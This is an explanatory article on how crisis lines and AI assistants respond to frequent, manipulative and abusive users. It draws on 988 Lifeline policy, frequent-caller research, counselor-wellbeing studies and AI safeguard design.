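# How helper systems should respond to users who manipulate or abuse them

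## What helplines, clinics and AI assistants offer, and to whom

The term "helper system" covers crisis lines, clinics and AI assistants, all of which people turn to in distress. Crisis lines offer anyone brief, immediate support by phone, text or chat. Clinics treat patients they know, over months or years. People bring many of the same troubles to AI assistants, which are computer programs that converse on almost any subject. Some users insult the helper, lie to it or make contact many times a day, and some of these users are also in danger of suicide. How a helper system can reasonably respond depends on how it works and who else needs it.

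Crisis lines date from the 1950s, when home telephones spread through richer countries. The Samaritans opened in Britain in 1953. *Preventing suicide* (2018), a World Health Organization handbook for groups that want to start a line, put the number worldwide at over 1,000. Much of the published data comes from one line, the US 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which replaced an older national number in July 2022. More than 200 independent centers answer its calls, texts and chats. A federal agency funds it, and the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health runs the network.

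The 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline received about 7.4 million contacts in fiscal year 2025, 23% more than the year before, according to GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026), an audit for the US Congress. In March 2026, volume was 15% higher than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). The number of users is smaller than the number of contacts because some people contact the line repeatedly. *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* counted 23.7 contacts per 1,000 residents in 2024 and estimated, after adjusting for repeat contacts, that 1.6% of the population had used the line. That is an average of about one and a half contacts per user, though some people call many times a month.

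Callers do not have to be suicidal. 988 Lifeline's *What to Expect* lists loneliness, money worries, illness and relationships among the reasons for calling. In two of the studies that WHO collects, 35% of calls to a US network came from people in suicidal crisis, and 29% of callers to an Australian line had current thoughts of self-harm or of not wanting to be alive. So any given caller is probably not suicidal, but the chance is far too high for a counselor to ignore.

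### A crisis-line contact, step by step

A 988 caller first hears a menu and hold music. A counselor then gives their name, asks whether the caller is safe, and listens, according to 988 Lifeline's *What to Expect When You Contact 988 For Support*. GAO put the average wait in 2025 at about 30 seconds. If the local center does not answer within about two minutes, the call generally passes to a national backup center.

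People who contact a helpline don't have to say who or where they are. This lets people who would never book an appointment get help, but the counselor may start with only a voice or a few lines of text. Callers may also overestimate how anonymous they are. 988 Lifeline tells users that "confidential" and "anonymous" mean different things. Its counselors take notes, and its centers keep contact records for at least three years.

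Some helplines practice nondirective listening, in which the worker offers support and lets callers find their own solutions. Others combine listening with problem-solving, and WHO reads the research as favoring that combination for callers in suicidal crisis. For example, *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* describes the five phases that the Dutch suicide prevention line 113 has usually followed in its chats: establishing rapport, clarifying the story, setting a goal, working it out, and closing.

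The 988 model adds a compulsory risk assessment, meaning questions that establish whether someone may harm themselves or others. Under 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, a guide for its centers, counselors must find out two things from every person: whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The guide recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text or chat. A yes to the first question leads to a fuller assessment of four matters:

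- desire to die
- intent to act on it
- capability of doing so
- buffers, the things that protect the person

The counselor and caller then work out a safety plan covering warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and how to make the surroundings safer. The counselor ends the conversation by referring the caller to other services, such as a local clinic, and offering follow-up where needed.

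988 counselors request police or an ambulance only as a last resort. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) permits this without the person's consent only when someone at imminent risk will not or cannot help secure their own safety, or when an attempt is already under way. In those cases, the counselor must request it. Imminent risk means the counselor believes the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon if nobody acts. A stated desire and intent to die, together with the capability, can establish this risk, but a wish to die alone does not.

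Calls to the 988 Lifeline rarely lead to an emergency dispatch. The Lifeline tells the public that under 2% of calls involve emergency services and that more than half of those dispatches have the caller's consent. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) supports the first figure, reporting dispatches on 2.0% of calls at one set of centers and 1.7% at the national backup centers from 2019 to 2023. The second figure is less certain. Across both sets, about 53% of dispatches with a known consent status were voluntary, but in some 7,600 further cases responders could not find the person and the records don't show whether they had consented. Including those cases lowers the share with known consent to 46%. Dispatch rates also varied widely between centers, at least in the past. In a 2007 sample of four centers, one sent help on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%.

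In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement. That fear gives callers who told the truth a reason to take it back. Some helplines never send emergency services, either on principle or because they operate where none could respond.

### How this differs from therapy

Most crisis lines treat each contact as a single session. The first free worker takes it, and lines discourage callers from seeking out the same worker again, because the line is always open but no one worker is always available. Conversations are short. On Crisis Text Line, a US text service, they usually last 15 to 45 minutes, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its volunteers are not medical professionals, and the service tells users that it cannot replace long-term counseling.

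A therapist has a chart, a treatment goal and, usually, another appointment with the patient next week. The two can agree on terms in advance and repair the relationship after a conflict. A crisis counselor may speak to a caller only once, and because the caller can hang up at any moment, the counselor cannot count on having time to repair a bad start. *Put your personality into the call*, an interview study of Australian men who had used helplines, found that some disengaged without the support they wanted when no real connection formed early on. A limit (a stated restriction on how, when or on what terms someone gets help) therefore becomes part of a continuing relationship in a clinic, while on a crisis line it may be set in the only conversation the caller and counselor ever have.

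The two groups of users overlap. In one North American study that WHO cites, a quarter of calls came from people who said they were already in mental health treatment.

### What an AI assistant is, and how its safeguards work

An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. This training gives the model fluency and wide knowledge, some of it dangerous. The developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad replies, so that it tends to answer helpfully, decline certain requests and respond to distress with care. This further training only makes such replies more likely, and unusual wording or a very long conversation can make them less likely again. Some users deliberately try to weaken the training's effect, a practice known as jailbreaking.

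Developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate programs that sort messages. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations. Its suicide and self-harm classifier triggers a banner on Claude.ai that points the user to a helpline, a trained professional or resources for their country. Other classifiers can block a reply before the user sees it.

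A more sensitive classifier misses fewer people in danger but flags more people who are fine. Anthropic has chosen to have its systems also look for fiction with strong suicide themes and for users who want to help someone else, so the banner is weak evidence that the user is at risk. That seems acceptable when a false alarm only puts an unwanted notice on a screen, but it would not be if the same trigger sent police to someone's home.

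An AI assistant can reply to a person in crisis immediately and at any hour, help them put the problem into words, and suggest whom to call. The support Anthropic describes consists of helpline contacts and a digital safety plan that the user makes. In an emergency, the company tells users to contact emergency services themselves or go to the nearest emergency room.

### Human and AI helpers compared

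Abuse wears people down. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues, 2026) lists abusive language among the strains of the job and cites earlier research in which 18% of crisis-line volunteers reported moderate to high distress and 16% said they might leave. An AI assistant does not tire, so repeated insults don't make it less able to answer the next user. Whether abuse could harm an AI system in some other way is an open question, and it already bears on whether such systems should be able to end a conversation.

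The two differ even more in capacity. In Matthews and colleagues' 2025 survey, 71% of the center leaders who answered the staffing question called their center understaffed, and the median center had 20 counselors. About one call in ten to 988 disconnects before a counselor answers. At the Veterans Crisis Line, a separate federal service, about 180 responders have special training for callers who are abusive, threatening or very frequent. When waits grow too long, those calls go to staff without the training, and GAO's *Vital Suicide Prevention Effort Must Improve to Meet Veterans’ Needs* (2025) found this happening increasingly often. A counselor who spends an hour with an abusive caller can't spend it helping someone else. A company can run many copies of an AI model at once, so a hostile user takes up computing power but rarely keeps another user waiting.

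Helplines and AI assistants don't always remember a user's earlier contacts. A crisis line may keep notes, but a different counselor reads them, if anyone does, and the line may be unable to match an anonymous caller to a record. An AI assistant can use what the user wrote earlier in the same conversation, up to a length limit. Whether it remembers previous conversations depends on the product and its settings, and a new chat may start with no history. Starting without history gives a previously abusive user a fair hearing, but the helper also loses earlier warning signs.

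A crisis counselor can send help to a person whose location can be found. Claude, as Anthropic describes its crisis support, refers users to help but leaves them to make the call. The counselor can do more, but that power is also more frightening, and some people may confide in an AI precisely because it can't send anyone.

Crisis lines and AI assistants also differ in what a deceptive user can get from them. Someone who deceives a crisis counselor mostly obtains time, attention or sexual gratification, which harms the counselor and other callers. Someone who deceives an AI assistant may obtain detailed, tailored information that helps a person harm themselves or others. A counselor has little of that knowledge and no reason to share it. AI developers therefore have to worry about manipulative users extracting harmful information, while crisis lines worry mainly about the time and attention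 these users take up.

### Four interests and one hard contact

Four parties have a stake in any such contact. The user may need help, even when they behave badly. A human helper has a claim to working conditions that do not injure them. Other people are waiting for help. Third parties also have a stake, such as a relative the caller threatens, a friend who phones because they fear for someone, or a stranger whom dangerous information could hurt.

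Suppose someone opens a chat by calling the helper stupid and useless, then writes that they want to die, and a minute later says it was a joke.

An insult on its own needs little response. The helper can ignore it, or name it and steer back to the help on offer, which is called redirection. Being firm protects the helper and people waiting, but it also makes the person more likely to leave before anyone can assess them.

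When an abusive user says they want to die, the helper should stay, slow down, tolerate the rudeness and ask about intent and capability. The user may then say it was a joke. If the helper takes that at face value, the contact ends and the next caller gets through. It may well have been a joke, but the user may also be taking it back out of embarrassment, because the helper replied coolly to the insult, or out of a sudden fear of the police. The words on the screen are the same in each case, so the helper can't tell from them which explanation is true.

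A 988 counselor must ask about suicide whatever the caller has said, and a yes requires the full assessment. If the caller answers "no, I told you, I was joking", the counselor has to judge whether to believe it. The caller could die if the counselor wrongly believes it. Wrongly doubting it could, at the extreme, send an emergency crew to someone who was never in danger and discourage them from contacting the line again.

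An AI assistant can show its banner after the second message and keep talking after the third, with almost no delay for anyone else waiting. But it has no counselor who can phone the user back the next day. If the fourth message asks for information that could help someone harm themselves, the assistant has to decide how much to rely on the word "joke."

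## Frequent contact and how services manage it

Some people, known to helplines as frequent callers, contact a crisis line every day, so its counselors may have to judge the same person's risk dozens of times a month. A person can call 50 times a month without being abusive, which means insulting, threatening, harassing or sexually using the helper. Services still worry about frequent callers because they take up time that other callers need and can leave counselors frustrated or worn out. It is also unclear how much the calls help them.

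### How many calls count as frequent

Researchers have never agreed on how many calls make someone a frequent caller. For *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention*, Mishara, Côté and Dargis searched the literature up to May 2020, found 738 records and kept 27 studies. Nine of the 27 gave no clear definition of a frequent caller, and nine more counted anyone who had called more than once. Only nine set a clear threshold of at least eight calls a month, and the reviewers used only those nine to describe frequent callers. A low threshold groups people who call twice over the course of a divorce with people who call twice in one morning.

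The best-known figures come from Lifeline, Australia's largest crisis line. In *Frequent callers to crisis helplines*, Spittal, Fedyszyn and colleagues analyzed its calls from December 2011 to May 2013 and found that about 3% of callers (2,594 people) made 60% of the calls. They defined a frequent caller as anyone who averaged at least 20 calls per 30 days over any period of a week or more, so five calls in one week were enough. Later writers often describe the group more narrowly, as people who call 20 or more times a month. Frequent callers made between 5 and 3,259 calls over the 18 months, with an average of 95.

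The 60% figure also excludes half of Lifeline's calls. Spittal and colleagues identified people by phone number, so they had to drop the 41% of calls that came from blocked numbers. They also dropped calls of under a minute and a few other kinds. Frequent callers made 247,547 calls, which was 60% of the remaining calls but 29% of all calls to Lifeline. The true share could be above or below 60%, depending on how often people with blocked numbers call.

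The US figure is much lower. In October 2020, 185 people made at least 30 calls each to the national line that later became 988, according to *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines* (Mishara and Côté, 2024), a presentation to crisis service workers. They were 0.2% of callers but made 7% of calls, averaging about two a day each. Even this count is probably too high, because Skype and some other phone services route all their users' calls through a single number, which makes many people look like one frequent caller.

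The US figure used a higher threshold and covered one month, whereas the Australian figure included all calls over 18 months from anyone who had a single heavy week. I therefore wouldn't read the gap between 60% and 7% as a difference between Australians and Americans.

Studies of two Asian services further show how much the definition of frequent contact can vary. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Experiences, perceptions and utilization of CareLine*, studied a Singapore phone service for older people and used a threshold of only 26 calls a year. Xu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling*, studied a Hong Kong text service for young people called Open Up. They used a clustering algorithm instead of a threshold, grouping repeat users by how long they kept coming back, how many contacts they made and on how many days, over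 a year of each user's contacts. The algorithm found a large group who came in a short burst, another who returned occasionally, and 70 people who came back nearly every week. Those 70 typically made about 115 contacts in the year, fewer than ten a month, so a threshold of 20 a month would probably have missed many of them.

| Service | Who counted as a heavy user | Share of users | Share of contacts |
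| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifeline Australia, 2011–13 (Spittal and colleagues) | Rate of 20 calls per 30 days, over any period of a week or more | 2.6% | 60% of traceable calls |
| US national line, October 2020 (Mishara and Côté) | 30 or more calls in the month | 0.2% | 7% of calls |
| CareLine, Singapore, 2016–24 (Lim and colleagues) | 26 or more calls a year | 0.7% | 68.5% of incoming calls |
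| Open Up, Hong Kong, 2018–22 (Xu and colleagues) | Pattern of use over a year | 0.3% | about 14% of sessions |

Frequent calling is often temporary. In the US data, 45% of one month's frequent callers made fewer than 30 calls the next month, in some cases because the line had limited their calls.

### Who calls often, and why

Illness and isolation recur across studies of frequent callers. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) combines several pieces of research that Lifeline's research foundation commissioned from the University of Melbourne. In one, staff at two Lifeline centers surveyed 317 callers, and 69 of them said they had called at least 20 times in the past month. When asked what had prompted their latest call, 86% of these 69 said they regularly called to let Lifeline know how they were feeling, 59% said there was nobody else they could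 talk to, and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis. More than half of the 69 could not work because of sickness or disability, compared with 19% of people who had called once.

These callers generally have other help. In a separate sample of Australian patients with depressive symptoms, those who used helplines at least weekly were also more likely to see psychologists, psychiatrists and several family doctors, and to visit emergency departments. Only 16 patients used helplines that often, so the details are uncertain. *Frequent Users of Crisis Helplines* (Middleton, 2017), a doctoral thesis that drew on the same data, reports that frequent users were less satisfied than others with their access to those services. Referring them elsewhere may therefore send them back to services that have already disappointed them.

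Nineteen of the surveyed frequent callers also gave longer interviews, and the researchers distinguished three patterns:

- Reactive callers phone when an outside event unsettles them.
- Support-seeking callers want emotional support because they can't cope with constant stress in their lives.
- Dependent callers phone out of habit and find the urge hard to resist. Pirkis and colleagues call them "addicted."

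Nineteen interviews suggest these patterns but are too few to show how common each one is. The same response won't suit all three. A plan for handling triggers might help a reactive caller, while someone who phones out of habit may need help changing the habit.

### Whether frequent callers are at higher risk of suicide

Studies disagree about whether frequent callers are more suicidal than other callers. Middleton, Gunn and colleagues, in *Systematic review of research into frequent callers to crisis helplines*, looked at 19 studies published up to 2012 and found no reported difference in suicidality between the two groups. Most of those studies counted anyone who called two or more times as frequent, which could easily have hidden a difference between the heaviest callers and the rest.

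Spittal and colleagues found that Lifeline's workers had identified suicide as a safety issue for 75% of frequent callers and 21% of other callers. However, the researchers counted a person as suicidal if a worker had recorded the issue on any call, and frequent callers gave workers far more opportunities to record it. Someone who makes 95 calls would have a 75% chance of at least one such record even if the chance on each call were only 1.5%. The finding shows that most frequent callers had raised suicide, or worried a worker about it, at some point, but not that a given call from one of them is riskier than a call from another caller.

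Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only people's first sessions. Software scored the risk from the words in the chat, and counselors could correct the score. Of the 70 heaviest users, 17% were at high or crisis-level risk, compared with about 8% of those who came in a short burst and 6% of those who never came back. This is better evidence that heavy users start out at higher risk, but the 17% is only 12 people, and the study covered only a text service for young people.

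Mishara and colleagues conclude that frequent callers are at least as suicidal as other callers, which seems about right to me. A stronger claim would need research that follows callers over time and records later attempts. Their conclusion is still enough reason for a counselor to ask the same questions about suicide on a person's hundredth call as on their first.

### The charge that they are bored or manipulative

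Some helpline workers believe that frequent callers are bored, chatty or manipulative and not really suicidal. Mishara and colleagues report this as an opinion, but Zeng (2025) restates it as fact in *Literature Review on Frequent Callers*, written for the charity that runs New Zealand's Lifeline, saying that repeat callers "are not actually in suicidal crisis." Zeng contradicts this elsewhere in the review, citing evidence that frequent callers are often in crisis and are not time wasters.

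Some evidence supports the charge. Most of the surveyed Lifeline callers phoned regularly to report how they felt, and most did not describe an immediate crisis. The conversations can also be difficult. Mishara and Côté's team assessed 318 calls from 24 randomly chosen frequent callers to the US line and found incoherence, irritation, aggression and nonstop talking. Half of the callers rejected every suggestion. In a 1988 study, helpers rated frequent callers as more hostile, controlling and self-focused than typical callers, but the study covered only nine frequent callers, and the raters were the helpers who had to answer their calls.

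Frequent callers still have real needs. Four in ten of those surveyed said they were in an immediate crisis, and 988 invites people to call about loneliness, among other things. People who phone for a chat may also phone in an emergency. CareLine exists partly to keep older people company, and 42% of its frequent callers' calls were about social care. But according to Lim and colleagues' figures, about 57 of the 64 frequent callers had also made an emergency call, and most such calls were requests for an ambulance.

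Spittal and colleagues removed "unwelcome" calls before their analysis, so their data on Lifeline's frequent callers exclude some of the contacts most likely to support the charge against these callers. There were only 7,634 of these calls, too few to change the general picture.

Helpers report feeling manipulated, but that is weak evidence that the caller intends to manipulate them. Mishara and colleagues suggest that some of the frustration comes from the crisis model. Crisis lines train workers to resolve an immediate crisis in one conversation, but the same person may call back the next day, still ill and isolated. The worker may then feel that they failed or that the caller tricked them, when neither is true.

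### Ten recommendations and their objections

Mishara and colleagues drew ten recommendations from the 27 studies. They rest mostly on clinical experience, and some of them conflict.

A helpline can restrict frequent callers' access in two ways. It can press them to stop calling or to call much less, or it can cap the number and length of their calls while still assessing suicide risk. Both approaches free up counselors, and supporters of caps think the limits also help callers regain control of their behavior. Critics call restricting access abandonment, meaning that it withdraws help from people who still need it and leaves them no workable way to get it. Restriction is also based on the assumption that some other service will help these callers more, but many of them have already tried the others.

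Another three approaches aim for consistency: assign one helper to each caller, write an individual plan that all helpers follow, or phone the caller at regular times. A single helper can get to know the caller but may deepen their dependence, and the caller loses the chance to find a helper who suits them better. Plans take staff time to write and update. Scheduled calls can leave a caller without help when they need it most, and some centers believe callers should take the initiative because it shows motivation.

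Crisis lines can also involve a frequent caller's family and friends, though some callers have nobody willing to be involved. Another option is to offer short structured programs for anxiety and depression, but these come close to psychotherapy, which most crisis lines do not consider their job.

The last three options are about staffing. The line can keep answering whenever a counselor is free, which costs nothing extra but doesn't ease the frustration some helpers feel. Regular supervision addresses that frustration, but it may not reduce the number of calls, and it could seem unfair if only frequent callers get better-supported helpers. Paid staff could replace volunteers on these calls, but this would cost more, and there is no evidence that callers do better.

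Mishara and Côté have since argued for consistency and warmth. They want each frequent caller to have a care plan built around that person's needs, rather than a plan for "managing" the caller. They would let callers keep talking to their favorite helpers where feasible, which goes against the usual practice of crisis lines. They would also require at least a minimal suicide risk assessment on every call.

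Their research on the US line helps explain the emphasis on warmth. In 210 calls from 105 frequent callers, counselors explored the problem 85% of the time but expressed no empathy in 47%. Callers were more likely to thank a counselor who had offered moral support and invited them to call again. This is only a correlation, and pleasant callers may draw more support from counselors.

### The Melbourne model

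Pirkis and colleagues combined several of these ideas into one proposed service. They argued that Lifeline's existing service reinforced frequent calling because people could call anonymously, as often as they liked, and felt better each time. Lifeline also lacked the capacity to answer every crisis call, and answered 83% of them in 2014.

Under the model, the line recognizes a frequent caller by phone number or by how they introduce themselves, and offers them a dedicated worker with extra training. Callers can decline. Those who accept give up their anonymity and agree with the worker on goals, when and how often they will call, and what to do in an emergency. The calls then become something like counseling sessions, with follow-up on the previous conversation and sometimes homework. The worker may also share a care plan with the caller's family doctor.

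The calls taper off over time, for example from daily to two or three a week, then weekly, fortnightly and monthly. A caller in acute crisis can still phone outside the agreed times but reaches the regular service. This exception largely answers the abandonment objection, since a person who has used up the week's appointments can still call in a crisis. But a caller who badly wants to talk can get around the limit by describing any bad evening as a crisis.

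Pirkis and colleagues saw the risk that callers might use both the new service and the old one and end up calling more. They recommended a randomized trial that would compare the model with usual care, count every call to either service, and measure whether callers got better and the overall cost. Ten years later, LifeLine International, a network of crisis lines, still described the model as "proposed" and cited no trial of it. The Veterans Crisis Line, however, already has specially trained responders for such callers.

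The evidence for the individual parts is thin too. Middleton and colleagues found three small intervention studies that reported fewer calls from frequent callers, one with 14 participants and another with five. A later Australian program gave callers a course of 12 calls from trained helpers. Participants were satisfied and some improved, but only 45% were still taking part at the end and there was no comparison group.

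The lack of comparison groups is a serious problem. A study that recruits people because they are calling a lot enrolls many of them at a peak, and nearly half of the US line's frequent callers dropped below the threshold within a month. The line had limited some of these callers, but others probably just had a better month. A program that did nothing could therefore appear to reduce calls. Even a real reduction is hard to interpret, because people also stop calling when they give up on a service.

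### The 2026 LifeLine International guide

LifeLine International's practice guide *Frequent Caller Management* (February 2026) rejects both "punitive denial of service" and discretionary limits on access as ineffective and possibly harmful. It advises managers to treat frequent calling as a behavior to address without judging the person's motives, and to talk openly with callers about their pattern of contact.

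LifeLine International supports some limits. It wants services to set realistic goals for reducing frequent use, keep each call focused on a single problem, and consider the Melbourne model, including its set call times. It seems to distinguish limits that a tired counselor imposes on the spot from those that are part of a considered plan. I think that is sensible, but the word "ineffective" goes further than the evidence. The few existing studies suggest that limits reduce calls, though nobody has shown that they leave callers better off. The stronger argument against cutting people off is that some of them are suicidal.

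In the guide, LifeLine International also tells services to keep a separate policy for abusive callers. It reasons that people who call to harass a worker or for sexual gratification have different motives and needs, even when they also call often. Separate policies work well for people who clearly fall into one group, but some callers belong to both.

Suppose a man calls a helpline 40 times a month, mostly to talk about his day, and swears at the counselor on two of those calls. If the helpline classifies him as an abusive caller, it may block him and miss the other 38 calls, including any in which he would have said he was suicidal. Classifying him only as a frequent caller would leave the swearing unaddressed. It makes more sense to apply the abuse policy to the two calls and the frequent-contact plan to the overall pattern, and to ask about his safety in either case.

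### Heavy users of AI assistants

The argument from scarce capacity mostly does not apply to AI assistants, because one user rarely keeps another waiting. Developers may cap usage to control computing costs, but that is a financial limit rather than a shortage of capacity.

The argument from dependence also applies to AI assistants, and may be stronger for them. The frequent callers whom Pirkis and colleagues interviewed kept calling partly because the calls made them feel better, they were isolated, they could stay anonymous and nothing stopped them. An AI assistant is available at any hour without a queue, and it never sounds bored. A crisis line also has a practical reason to want dependent callers to need it less, whereas a company that sells subscriptions may benefit when people keep coming back.

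It is harder to tell whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to a text or voice version of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on the chatbot, and socialized less with other people.

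The randomized trial can support causal claims about voice versus text, but not about heavy versus light use, because participants decided for themselves how long to spend with the chatbot. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. Something else, such as illness or losing a job, could also have caused both.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The longest of its experiments lasted a week.

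The two results are compatible because a chatbot conversation can relieve loneliness tonight but, over a year, replace friendships that would have relieved it for longer. Nightly calls to a crisis line raise much the same worry. Nobody has run the long experiment needed to settle the question for either chatbots or crisis lines. A chatbot study would have to randomly assign people to more or less use, or to a program that helps them cut down, and follow them for months.

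Until then, parts of the helpline approach seem worth borrowing. An assistant that can see a pattern of heavy use could raise it openly and without reproach, ask what the person gets from the conversations, and encourage contact with friends or a doctor. The person could choose their own limits, as in the Melbourne model, with an exception for crises. An assistant with no memory of earlier chats can do little of this.

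A fixed cutoff would be harder to justify for an assistant than for a crisis line, which can at least point to other callers who are waiting. An assistant that shuts out a frequent user who is in danger exposes them to the same risk of abandonment without freeing up anyone's time.

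## Harassment, sexual calls and pranks on crisis lines

Whether a contact is abusive depends on how the person treats the helper, so loud anger alone is not enough. A man is abusing a counselor if he quietly tells her she is too stupid for the job, but not if he screams about his landlord.

US centers work from the 988 Lifeline's *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations* (2020), which the Lifeline updated in February 2024 and does not appear to have replaced since. The Lifeline draws the line somewhat differently. It wants centers to train counselors to distinguish people who are angry, or whose mental health makes it hard for them to moderate their behavior, from people who are "truly inappropriate." That test depends partly on the caller's state of mind, which a counselor can only guess at from what she hears.

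Conduct is therefore easier to judge, but it is a weaker guide to how the counselor should respond. Someone who insults a counselor may also be close to suicide, so the counselor can object to the behavior but should still ask the questions about risk.

Crisis lines group pranks and false emergency reports with abuse because both misuse the service, though neither fits the definition well. A joke call may waste a counselor's time without insulting anyone, and a false report mainly endangers the person whose home the police then visit.

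### How common abusive contacts are

Nobody counts abusive contacts across the 988 network, according to NPR's *988 crisis hotline counselors are sometimes targeted by sexually abusive callers* (October 2024). The only US figure comes from Lines for Life, a center in Portland, Oregon, where slightly more than 1% of nearly 5,000 monthly interactions were abusive, or about 50 a month. Lifeline Australia said 2% of its calls were "unwelcome" in SBS's *Funny breathing and other sounds* (about 2022), which would be about 60 a day out of more than 3,000.

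The two rates measure slightly different things. NPR includes pranks among abusive contacts, whereas Lifeline Australia describes unwelcome calls as sexual, abusive or threatening. One center out of more than 200 is a poor basis for a national estimate, but applying the Portland rate to the 6.5 million contacts that Matthews and colleagues report for 988 in 2024 would give about 65,000 abusive contacts.

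Both counts also depend on workers recognizing abuse. Kathy, a Lifeline Australia volunteer, told SBS that she did not realize what one of her first sexual callers was doing until a supervisor listened in. Workers can also mistake a strange but sincere call for an abusive one.

Some counselors can get many abusive calls even when the average is low. Lily Lantz, who worked at PATH Crisis Center in Bloomington, Illinois, told NPR that she spoke to people who were masturbating on almost every shift. If 1% of contacts were abusive and a counselor took 20 contacts per shift, she would get an abusive one about every five shifts. PATH may have a higher rate than Portland, but abusive calls also cluster. Lantz got fewer after moving to day shifts, and the Australian workers said that sexual callers usually target women and that someone who makes one such call tends to call again during the same shift.

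For *How Demanding Is Volunteer Work at a Crisis Line?* (2021), Willems, Drossaert and colleagues surveyed 543 volunteers at a Dutch listening service. About a fifth said they regularly or often got callers with sexual intentions, and 14% said the same of callers who scold, manipulate, discriminate or pick quarrels. Most of the volunteers worked only four to six hours a week.

### What counselors say it does to them

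Sercombe, Devine and colleagues (2024), in *Holding the Line*, asked 422 Australian crisis supporters which parts of the job had harmed their mental health or well-being. Of these, 40.3% named sexual callers and 41.0% named argumentative callers, who are not necessarily abusive. The most common answer, at 44.1%, was callers who expected more than the supporter could give. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not hold for the whole workforce.

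The Dutch volunteers found callers who scold, manipulate or pick quarrels more stressful than sexual callers, rating them 2.5 and 1.9 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. Only suicidal callers scored higher, at 2.8. More than half of these volunteers were over 65, and they may have felt less exposed than a young woman who answers calls full time.

Willems and colleagues found that volunteers who were more affected by insulting or manipulative callers reported more distress and were somewhat more likely to plan to leave, though both correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.14). The abuse may wear volunteers down, or volunteers who are already worn down may find the same calls harder to bear.

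Some counselors leave because of harassment. Five former 988 counselors told NPR that sexual harassment had put them off working for the line again, and a sixth, who used the name Daisy, said she had quit over the abuse. NPR was looking for people with such experiences, so its interviews can't show how often counselors leave for this reason. Losing even a few matters because 79% of the center leaders Matthews and colleagues surveyed said they had difficulty retaining staff, though the survey did not measure how much abuse contributes.

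Abusive calls may also harm other callers. Kathy said that she is now on alert when a man opens by saying he is lonely, although loneliness is a good reason to call. Her colleague Simon described how hard it is to go straight from the frustration of a sexual call to someone in deep crisis. Cooney and McCashin (2022) interviewed 13 volunteers for *Experiences and wellbeing of Samaritans crisis line volunteers in Ireland*, and one described callers who seemed set on destroying her self-esteem. Dutch volunteers interviewed for *Mental wellbeing in crisis line volunteers* also expressed irritation at callers who open with a suicide threat, apparently to shock. A volunteer who comes to hear such threats as provocation could miss a real one.

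### The order of steps

The general part of the 988 Lifeline guidance applies to every type of abusive contact. Combined with the advice on naming inappropriate behavior, it gives roughly this order:

1. Ask directly whether there is an emergency, including thoughts of suicide, any self-harm today and thoughts of harming someone else.
2. State what the line can offer: referrals, a visit from a mobile crisis team where appropriate, or immediate help through 911.
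3. Name the behavior and warn that the conversation will end unless it changes.
4. End the conversation firmly and say why.

The Lifeline presents most of this as a list of bullet points, so counselors have some freedom over the order, but they must ask the risk questions before hanging up. Side Effects Public Media's *Sexually abusive calls burden 988 mental health crisis line counselors* reports that Vibrant, which runs the network, expects centers to let counselors end unproductive calls, but only once they judge the person safe.

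Helplines with a different purpose can end abusive calls sooner. *Abusive callers*, part of a British Red Cross manual for helpline operators, tells workers to first challenge the caller tentatively and ask whether there is anything else they would like to talk about. If the behavior continues, the worker gives a warning and then hangs up, with no step for asking about suicide. The British Red Cross tells workers to hang up as soon as they have said they will, because lingering sends a mixed message.

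If a counselor objects to the behavior first, the caller may hang up before she can assess the risk of suicide. 988 Lifeline has its counselors ask about suicide first, which makes sense for a service whose main purpose is preventing suicide, but it means they spend more time with people who called to abuse them.

When someone is repeatedly abusive, counselors are supposed to say that the center is tracking the contacts so it can take any necessary action, even if it is unclear whether the center can do anything. The warning may deter some people, but others will call again, find that nothing happens, and take the next warning less seriously.

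### What changes with the type of contact

988 Lifeline's advice on shouting and cursing is mostly about calming the conversation. Counselors should keep their own voice down, avoid orders such as "calm down", and focus on what the caller considers the biggest problem. In chats and texts, they should avoid all capitals and exclamation points, which can look aggressive, but they don't need to correct a user's capitals if the content is acceptable. If this fails, a supervisor can take over the conversation or call a repeat abuser back to explain what the center will do. The Lifeline suggests that a new voice may disrupt the control the person has been trying to establish. For severe abuse, pressing charges is an option.

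The Lifeline's description of harassment covers repeated calling and disconnecting, back-to-back contacts meant to keep others out, and conference calls that connect counselors to one another. It can also include a high volume of contacts. Volume alone would make many frequent callers who are ill or isolated count as harassers, but the Lifeline adds that the person may be contacting the line out of distress or frustration. Counselors should first listen for a need that earlier conversations missed. If the person wants neither crisis help nor referrals, the counselor explains what the line is for, repeats the emergency options and ends the contact.

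Contacts with sexual content need more careful judgment at the start, because people also call about relationships and their own sexuality. Counselors should treat every contact as appropriate until something shows otherwise. Once they notice signs of sexual use, they keep replies short, point out those signs neutrally and let the caller respond. They refuse requests for a counselor of a particular gender. If the sexual use is clear, they end the conversation firmly but respectfully.

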